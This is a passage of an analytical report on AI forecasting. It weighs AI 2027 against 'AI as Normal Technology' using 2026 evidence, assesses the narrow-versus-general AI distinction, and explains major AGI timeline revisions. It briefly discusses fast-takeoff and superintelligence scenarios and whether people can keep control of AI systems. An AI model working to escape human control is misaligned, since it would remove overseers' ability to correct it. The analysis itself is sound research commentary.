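Business use of AI looks much more like the decades-long process that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before.

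Neither GDP nor output per hour has grown outside its recent range. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but it isn't evidence against AI 2027, which places its large economic effects in the second half of 2027. Its key figures for 2026 cover revenue, investment and electricity, not GDP.

The scenario's forecast for jobs is harder to judge. In it, AI takes some jobs in late 2026 and throws the market for junior programmers into turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the fall, according to Business Standard (October 2026), which suggests that students expect trouble finding work. But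 Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak market for beginners probably explains part of the gap.

These results are consistent with both forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more work to consist of directing and checking AI, and say their expectations for labor are at the aggressive end of what economists predict.

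| Measure | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of AI research | About 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | AI nowhere close to improving itself | Estimated at 1.7 times for all progress at Anthropic |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | No figure | About $65 billion |
| Use by businesses | Many companies find uses for unreliable agents | Slow, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous | A quarter of US businesses |
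| Productivity and GDP | No figure for 2026 | Gains over decades | No visible jump |
| Jobs | Turmoil for junior programmers | Gradual shift toward supervising AI | Weaker employment of young people in exposed jobs; cause disputed |
| Forecasting world events | AI much better than people at every cognitive task by December 2027 | AI won't clearly beat trained teams | Probably level with superforecasters |

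### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

On May 1, 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AGI is not a milestone", an essay in which they argued that no threshold of ability would bring sudden effects. In September they published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August, and some readers took this as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed, because they expect effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". In their view, the argument doesn't depend on whether a new model is weak or a breakthrough.

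That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about AI's use and its effects can count against the forecast, not the mathematical proofs of 2026 or any benchmark. "AI as Normal Technology" also describes its view as partly a prescription, since people can choose to adopt AI slowly. This makes the forecast harder to test, because an unusually fast rollout might show only that people had ignored the advice.

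When AI 2027 asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They acknowledged that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also replied to Scott Alexander, who had criticized the essay for barely mentioning self-improving AI. They argued that most limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They added that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving systems. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, that second claim looked wrong within fourteen months. The estimate doesn't refute the first claim, which is more important.

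Their original essay made two predictions that are easier to check. It said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting world events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting skill, so there is no reason to think they forecast nearly as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that people forecast with data, training and computers, and that teams who do so come close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy.

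The best models now probably match superforecasters, so the forecasting prediction still holds, but only narrowly. The persuasion prediction looks worse. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donating costs people money, but many are glad to give it, so this is close to, but not quite, persuading them to act against their self-interest, which is what the prediction was about.

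*AI is not normal technology*, an essay from May 2026, suggests that the normal-technology argument remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about whether hospitals will take 20 years to change how they work.

### Where both can be right

Most of AI 2027 takes place inside OpenBrain, a company that both builds the AI and uses it. OpenBrain doesn't need a regulator's approval to let a model choose the next experiment, and it loses little when an experiment fails. Few organizations have weaker barriers to adoption. AI could therefore take over AI research in 2027 while most hospitals, courts and schools went on much as before. So far, research at the leading laboratories has sped up while company profits have been mostly unaffected, which fits that combination.

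The two texts do conflict over what happens next. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within four months and then overcomes the outside world's obstacles too. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and reject the idea of a fast takeoff. They also think people can keep control of AI systems without first working out how to give them the right goals.

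Much of this depends on how far bottlenecks limit research. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast programmers would only double its speed. For it to go 50 times as fast, as OpenBrain does by September 2027 in AI 2027, AI would also have to choose experiments so well that the laboratory needed only about a fiftieth as many, or could use much smaller ones. That is why Kokotajlo and Lifland put so much weight on research taste.

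*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides early evidence on this. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on eight research tasks, and that this efficiency had doubled about every three months. Eight tasks are a small sample, and at that rate, going from 2.3 to 50 would take more than four further doublings, or a little over a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this obstacle to persist, and it seems to be weakening.

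The disagreement also leads to different policies. On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project, and in November he and his coauthors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb many kinds of surprises, and focus mostly on how people deploy AI. In September 2025 the two sides were writing a joint statement of what they agreed on.

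### Observations that would separate them

The clearest test of the November forecast is whether, by the end of 2027, a leading company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. If the leading laboratories are still hiring researchers in 2029 because they need them, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, AI 2027 will have been wrong about the step that the rest of its argument depends on. A company could keep its staff for legal or public relations reasons, so a better test for outsiders is whether progress slows when the staff are away.

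If that machine arrives, the months afterward will matter more than its arrival. If a company gets ten times as many good ideas but improves its models only twice as fast, that would confirm that computing power and experiments set the pace. Several years of progress in a few months would refute the claim that outside limits keep AI normal, at least for AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best evidence will come from fields where mistakes do serious harm. It would seriously weaken their view if doctors, courts and air traffic controllers handed most of their decisions to AI within two or three years of its becoming able to make them. Productivity growth of 4% or more for several years running would also be hard to reconcile with their view. They plan to turn their testing project into a warning system that shows when AI agents cross the thresholds needed for large effects in particular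 fields. Researchers could then measure the delay between that date and the effects themselves.

An economy little changed by AI in 2027 would do little to show which forecast is right, because both predict one for at least the first half of the year. The same would be true if AI solved more mathematical problems, unless the pace at which people outside the laboratories adopt AI also changed.

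## Whether the narrow-versus-general distinction helped

Most of the official documents written before 2022 divided AI into narrow and general. This division described AI at the time, when almost every system did one task or a few related ones. It also implied a theory about progress, that general AI would need a separate breakthrough and that success at single tasks was therefore little evidence of when general AI would arrive.

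The description was accurate, since AlphaGo couldn't play chess. The breakthrough theory was a guess about the future, but it used the same words, so a reader could easily accept both together. The 2016 White House report moved directly from the description to the theory when it inferred a "broad chasm" from the fact that each application needed its own methods.

Few people argued for the theory in detail. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared working on the danger of evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right that some kinds of AI were centuries away, but had looked for a systematic case for that view and found none.

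### How the theory changes what counts as evidence

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 is 90% sure of the breakthrough theory and gives the other 10% to the view that existing methods will become general as researchers extend them. They put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 5% if the theory is right and 50% if it is wrong, so their forecast is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

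Then a program beats a champion at Go. The forecaster thinks this had a 50% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. The two chances are close because researchers would keep mastering single tasks either way. The chance that the theory is wrong rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 11.8%, and the forecast rises from 9.5% to 10.3%. Even five independent successes like this would raise the forecast to only about 15%.

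Suppose instead that the news is a single model that translates, answers questions and writes code after one kind of training. The forecaster thinks this had a 5% chance if the theory is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. The forecaster's probability that the theory is wrong rises to 47%, and the forecast rises to 26%.

The forecaster reasons correctly both times, but the result depends on how they classify the evidence. If they classify the new model as narrow because it only predicts text, they will treat it like another Go program and stop at 10.3%. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024), written two years after ChatGPT's release, reports that many people still considered it narrow because it was limited to a single text-based chat task. That is a poor test of narrowness, because it would also classify a lawyer who works only by email as narrow.

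AI researchers may not have held the theory very firmly. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked separately about many narrow systems that together cover people's paid tasks and about one broad system that covers them on its own. The median respondent gave even odds that narrow systems would cover 90% of tasks within 25 years, and that a broad system would do so within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

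The forecasts for narrow and broad systems were at most seven and a half years apart, a small gap. If respondents had thought that generality needed a discovery nobody had made, they should have expected the broad system much later. The questions about the two systems did share a page, which may have pulled the answers together, and 45 of the 164 people who finished the survey were attending a conference on human-level AI, a group that expected everything sooner.

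### The case that it did harm

The distinction made it easy for officials to put off thinking about general AI. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council used it to set the risks of superintelligence largely aside. Officials who thought in these two categories had no reason to prepare for systems between a spam filter and a machine that matches people at everything. Those systems include the models that governments later wrote rules for because they might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

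The narrow-versus-general distinction had no separate category for language models. GPT-3 could attempt a wide variety of tasks but did few of them dependably, so people could call it general for its breadth or narrow for its unreliability. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who sat on the 2026 AI100 panel, argued that the best language models already were AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct isn't yet general enough. European lawmakers had to create a new legal category, the general-purpose AI model, to put duties on the developers of such systems.

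It is harder to show that the distinction caused the delay in policy. Karnofsky's post, published five months before the White House report, offers a rough comparison. Karnofsky dropped the distinction and considered "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave this at least a 10% chance within 20 years, the same period for which the White House letter called general AI "very unlikely". On the US intelligence agencies' standard scale, "very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance, so the two estimates may have been close.

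Yet the council recommended almost no change in policy, while Karnofsky announced plans to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for grants. They seem to have differed mainly in how they treated a small chance of an enormous event, which a private funder can act on more easily than a government. The council might well have reached the same conclusion without distinguishing general AI from narrow AI.

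### The case that it helped

The breakthrough theory did help forecasters avoid some errors. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its methods didn't lead to general AI. Someone who moved their date for general AI several years closer after every famous win at a game would have expected it far too early.

The distinction should also have encouraged caution about self-driving cars. A car that copes with a highway in good weather can do only a narrow version of driving. City driving includes rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, that people handle with general knowledge. But the 2016 AI100 panel described AI as a collection of specialized systems and still expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon. The distinction gave people a reason not to expect a self-driving car to do office work soon, but it didn't help them judge how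 hard driving was.

The distinction also reminded people that a machine can be very good at one thing and poor at another, which is still true. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times.

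The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then used the six attempts to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in total. The five averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on certain questions.

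People and models were weakest at different tasks. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on vision (84%). The models did the opposite on the final questions, scoring 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on vision. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

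A forecaster still can't assume that an AI able to prove a famous theorem will count coffee mugs correctly every time. But the results give little support to the theory that AI still needs some separate breakthrough. A model that lacked an ability altogether would fail all four versions of a question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-version families with any error had errors on just one version, so these models can usually do the task but sometimes make mistakes.

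The test also makes people look better relative to models than a random set of easy questions would. While designing it, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and only families whose original question at least three of four people had got right. People still answered only 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly. The researchers didn't ask people to repeat their answers, but someone with a 90.8% chance on each of four independent questions would get all four right only 68% of the time, so people might do badly on the stricter measure too.

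### Transformative AI and AI services

Several researchers have tried to replace the distinction. The term "transformative AI" classifies systems by how much they change the world, which is what governments mostly care about, rather than by how they compare with a person. It includes narrow systems, such as one that greatly speeds up science but can't do much else.

The new term soon had several definitions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues required it to replace people in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposed three levels. The lowest requires lasting change in one area, such as the change nuclear weapons brought to warfare, and only the highest requires change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The same person could expect the lowest level in 2025 and the highest in 2070.

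Little evidence suggests that the term "transformative AI" improved forecasts. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence, a general form of AI, a 10% chance within nine years. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, though it should be easier to reach. Forecasting transformative AI also requires predicting how people will use the technology, and forecasters have predicted AI's social effects less accurately than its test scores.

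Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, questioned whether general AI had to be a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a growing collection of AI services, such as translation and engineering design, along with services that develop new services. Once the collection could provide whatever people asked for, it would amount to general intelligence, even if no single machine resembled a person. Drexler expected high-level services to arrive before general-purpose agents.

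Language models have partly contradicted this picture. Developers now adapt one broad model for translation, coding and medical advice, so much of the generality came before the specialized services. But Drexler also pointed out that a narrow service may need broad knowledge, since a good translator benefits from knowing history, psychology and chemistry. This was a good reason to doubt that a system built for one text task would stay narrow.

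Drexler gave no dates, but he suggested watching whether AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research. If it does, progress should speed up well before any machine can do everything a person can. Officials could have tracked this without agreeing on what AGI means, and they would have had a useful warning sign by 2026, when METR estimated that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

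### Levels and scores

Other replacements keep the idea of generality but measure it by degrees. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a grid that separates narrow from general systems and ranks their performance from "emerging" to "superhuman". They classed AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an emerging general one.

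This solved the problem of where to put a broad but unreliable model, and would probably have helped the US National Security Commission describe GPT-3 in 2021. But the levels are too wide and too loosely defined for forecasting. Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks a system must do well to move from "emerging" to "competent", or say exactly what share of them it must pass. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of their paper placed AI only at the emerging level. ChatGPT was already at that level in 2023, so the label hadn't changed despite two years of fast progress.

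In March 2026, another group at the company proposed a finer measure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and proposes comparing an AI system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It profiles only imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning. Todd notes that employers mostly hire specialists, so a system could beat the median adult at every faculty and still be worse than the people who do a given job.

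*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives scores for real systems. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

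| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate, it would reach 95 in about September 2028. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, reached a similar estimate by considering the missing abilities one by one. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, he gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

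But two models are a weak basis for a trend. Scores also can't keep rising steadily without progress in storing memories, because a model that can't learn anything lasting after its training scores at most 90. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will fix almost everything else, but that lasting learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. Their forecast therefore keeps a small part of the breakthrough theory, but it is much easier to check because it specifies the missing ability. *Humanity's First Exam* can't show whether a model has that ability, since each question is a separate task that requires no memory of earlier ones.

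Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however well it does mathematics. He compares the ordinary average with stricter ones that penalize uneven results. For two abilities scored at 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 30, and the harmonic mean is 18. Averaging across this whole range of methods cuts GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

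The stricter score, the geometric mean, is sensitive to an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make it zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. A number ten times as large would still be tiny but would give about 20%. The better way of averaging depends on the purpose. A job that needs all ten abilities is limited by the weakest, while a company that only wants help with mathematics can ignore how well the model hears.

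Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. It also can't measure progress beyond the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the proofs of autumn 2026 would not have added any points. The measure is useful only if someone keeps it up to date, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

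Forecasters can use a capability index without deciding what counts as general. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one continuous scale. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Forecasters can extend this trend and find out within months whether they were right. But no one knows what score a model would need to do most jobs, so even a perfect forecast of the index wouldn't give a date for AGI.

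### Forecasts that did without the distinction

The distinction doesn't seem to have been the main reason forecasters expected too little progress, because people who never used it made the same mistake. Benchmark forecasters only had to predict a score, not decide whether a model was narrow or general. Yet the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, as did LEAP's experts on FrontierMath. The AI Digest forecasts for 2025 were much better, but they looked only a year ahead and came from people who followed AI closely.

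Something like the breakthrough theory may have influenced benchmark forecasts too. The researchers who introduced MATH thought solving it would probably take new methods, not just larger models. This is the council's argument applied to a single test. People can believe the next step needs a new idea without mentioning general AI, so banning the word "general" would not have removed this source of error.

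Asking about general AI also didn't stop people from changing their minds. Metaculus users brought their date for AGI forward by decades before ChatGPT came out, while surveyed AI researchers hardly moved theirs. Both groups were forecasting general AI, so the distinction can't explain why one revised its date much more than the other. It also can't explain the gap between the researchers' dates for AI being able to do all tasks and all occupations, since both questions were about general AI.

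The distinction probably did the most harm in official reports, where writers used it in place of a probability. If the White House council had estimated the probability that one of its milestones, a single method that covers several kinds of task, would arrive within five years, its successors could have compared that estimate with GPT-3 in 2020 and asked whether they still believed in a chasm between narrow and general AI.

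## What caused the major revisions

Since 2020, forecasters have made most of their large revisions in four periods: after GPT-3 and the research on scaling, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, after the first reasoning models, and in 2025 and 2026, when many moved their dates later and then much earlier. AI improved in all four periods, but publicity, money and the opinions of other forecasters changed too, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the revisions.

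Two forecasters explained why they changed their minds in enough detail for others to check. Ajeya Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Rob Wiblin weighed seven pieces of evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026.

Each row of this table compares answers to the same question. The dates are medians unless the row gives a probability.

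| Events | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) and larger models up to mid-2022 | Cotra: 2050 (September 2020) | 2040 (August 2022) |
| The same | Metaculus: about 2070 (2020) | 2040 (October 2022) |
| The same | AI researchers: 2061 (2016) | 2060 (summer 2022) |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) | AI researchers: 2060 (summer 2022) | 2047 (October 2023) |
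| ChatGPT through to the reasoning models o1 and o3 (late 2024) | Metaculus: 2040 (October 2022) | 2031 (early 2025) |
| A disappointing GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kokotajlo: 2028 (April 2025) | 2030 (November 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kokotajlo: December 2030 (January 2026) | Mid-2029 (April 2026) |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic (November 5, 2026) | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 10, 2026) |

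### Cotra's estimate from computing power

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. She told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that she took this to mean tenfold faster growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford that much. Nobody knew the amount needed, so she made several estimates based on biological comparisons and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The largest estimate was the total computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She estimated the date by projecting how fast spending would grow, hardware would get cheaper and training methods would become more efficient.

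Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these projections with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra expected effective computing power (raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI was roughly a factor of a trillion. Closing it would take almost 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

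Most of the error came from the efficiency of training methods, which improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold Cotra assumed. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She lowered this figure because she thought researchers would improve faster on a simple, well-defined test than on the broad abilities that matter, but even 1.7-fold would have been much too low. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

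Cotra's own revision came much earlier. Zach Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported it on August 3, 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release. Cotra now gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, up from 15%. That corresponds to evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, since (0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) = 3.05. These were her reasons for the earlier date:

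| Reason, roughly from most to least important | Type of reason |
|---|---|
| AI might only need to automate AI research, not all of science | New argument |
| It might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so cheaper training could be enough | New argument |
| A language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain might be enough | New argument |
| Profitable products would attract more spending on research | New argument |
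| Deep learning had kept improving with scale | New evidence |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted | New evidence |
| Computing power per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times her original figure | Corrected error |

Only two of Cotra's seven reasons for the revision were news about AI, and neither was near the top. She had mostly expected the first, since she had already given an 80% chance that scaling would work. New results may have prompted her to rethink her other assumptions, but she mainly credits conversations with colleagues such as Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. An event can therefore precede a revision by a few months without being its main cause.

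### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT is the best test of whether publicity changes forecasts, because it was much more widely known than earlier models but not much more capable. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. According to Wiblin, Epoch AI's capability index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

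The timing of the revisions fits publicity better than measured progress alone, which should not have produced a special jump after ChatGPT. Metaculus users and Cotra, who already followed language models, revised their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Surveyed AI researchers, many of whom worked on other kinds of AI, had barely changed their forecasts by the summer of 2022, then shifted them by 13 years over the next fourteen months.

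The researchers' revision may still have been rational. Steady progress justifies an earlier date if people had expected it to slow down, and GPT-4 came out before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT also made much higher spending on AI more likely, because it showed that very large numbers of people wanted a language model product. Only months earlier, in August 2022, Cotra had been surprised that companies had not done more to turn language models into products. In a model like hers, higher spending brings the date closer even if the product contains no new science.

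A survey in early 2023 could have separated the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The closest substitute is the persuasion tournament's follow-up, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the follow-up gave a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Their median in the original tournament, which closed a month before ChatGPT's release, was 2.75%. ChatGPT therefore seems to have had little effect on this group's views, though a forecaster could be very impressed by ChatGPT and still think such growth almost impossible.

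Measured progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but the public hardly noticed. According to 80,000 Hours, by January 2025 the heads of AI companies expected AGI in two to five years and appeared to have recently moved their dates earlier. In March 2025, METR published its time horizons, which gave outsiders a trend they could extend themselves. No large survey compared opinion just before and just after the reasoning models were released, so it's unclear how far their effect spread.

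### The move to later dates in 2025

By October 2025 many people who followed AI had become more pessimistic about its progress. Wiblin recalls that reasoning models didn't seem to have generalized as much as hoped, and that most people found AI agents too unreliable to use. GPT-5 matched the existing trend in capabilities, but the public considered it a flop. In October Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, called agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work.

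Whether a later date was justified depends on what the forecaster had expected. AI 2027 predicted that progress would keep accelerating, so an AI model that only stayed on trend counted against its forecast. Its forecasting model also contained mistakes that needed correcting. A forecaster who had expected the trend to continue did not have these reasons to revise.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by Ryan Greenblatt, extended METR's trend at one doubling every 170 days. At that rate, in about four years AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time, which implies a starting time horizon of roughly 26 minutes. This was a reasonable reading of the data, but METR's figure for the Mythos preview, published about nine months after GPT-5's release, was 3 hours 6 minutes. Growth from 26 minutes to that figure means a doubling roughly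 every three months.

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for AGI moved two years later. The passing of a year without AGI could explain about half of that shift. The rest is harder to defend, because Epoch AI's index was still rising at the faster rate and, by February 2026, programmers had been using Claude Opus 4.5 for more than two months.

In January 2026, just as opinion was reversing, Wiblin finished an explanation of why forecast dates were moving later. He now says it might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He had argued that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would eventually make them cost more than people. He has since partly withdrawn this argument. A Redwood Research analysis found that successful AI work still cost about 3% as much as human work, because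 models were mainly computing for longer on bigger tasks. He had mistakenly compared the cost of an answer with that of earlier answers instead of with the cost of paying a person to do the same task.

### The reversal of 2026

In December 2025 Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others were finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects on its own. Wiblin knows of no breakthrough behind this, and thinks models had become reliable enough at each step to get through a long series of them. If so, steady progress had made models suddenly more useful. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of 100-step projects without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%.

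By July, Wiblin had moved his own dates about one year earlier. Five of the developments he reviewed supported the change: useful agents, revenue, faster research at Anthropic, Mythos's jump in ability, and the lower cost of answering. METR's time horizons had grown about as fast as he expected, and he found AI's first notable mathematical result ambiguous. Only AI's poor performance at messy real-world work pointed toward a later date. One of his examples was an AI that managed a café in Stockholm. It ordered 120 eggs though the café had no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

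Greenblatt also reversed his view. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 but now expects it to be faster. He and Wiblin both give reasons based on what AI could do, as one would expect if technical evidence drove the change. But Wiblin also thinks the general mood about AI has swung wildly since 2021, "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

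The sharpest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two weeks later, John Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the US defense news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Its headline admits an error much more openly than most of the forecasts in this history. The report shows how quickly the news reached people who work on defense, but not how many experts changed their minds, because journalists are more likely to report on those who did than on those who didn't.

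Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of these people should have updated earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. But there was some reason to wait for METR, because a company that benefits from looking fast may claim to be accelerating whether or not it is, which makes its claim weaker evidence than an outside assessment. METR's assessment wasn't fully open, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

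In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then decided that people were reacting too strongly. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts Anthropic would agree. A survey at OpenAI implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, but it compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it probably understates the total effect.

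Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In a model he borrows from Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of that computing power speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. If overall progress doubled, that would leave a factor of about 1.6 for AI and everything else, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI, so this objection weakens their estimate only slightly. More importantly, he argues that faster AI research doesn't show how soon AI will master work outside AI research, so people who doubted that step have learned little about it from METR.

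Future revisions may rest on even less public evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Wiblin says the best models had already reached the limit of METR's time-horizon test by July.

### Other forecasters, different respondents, and money

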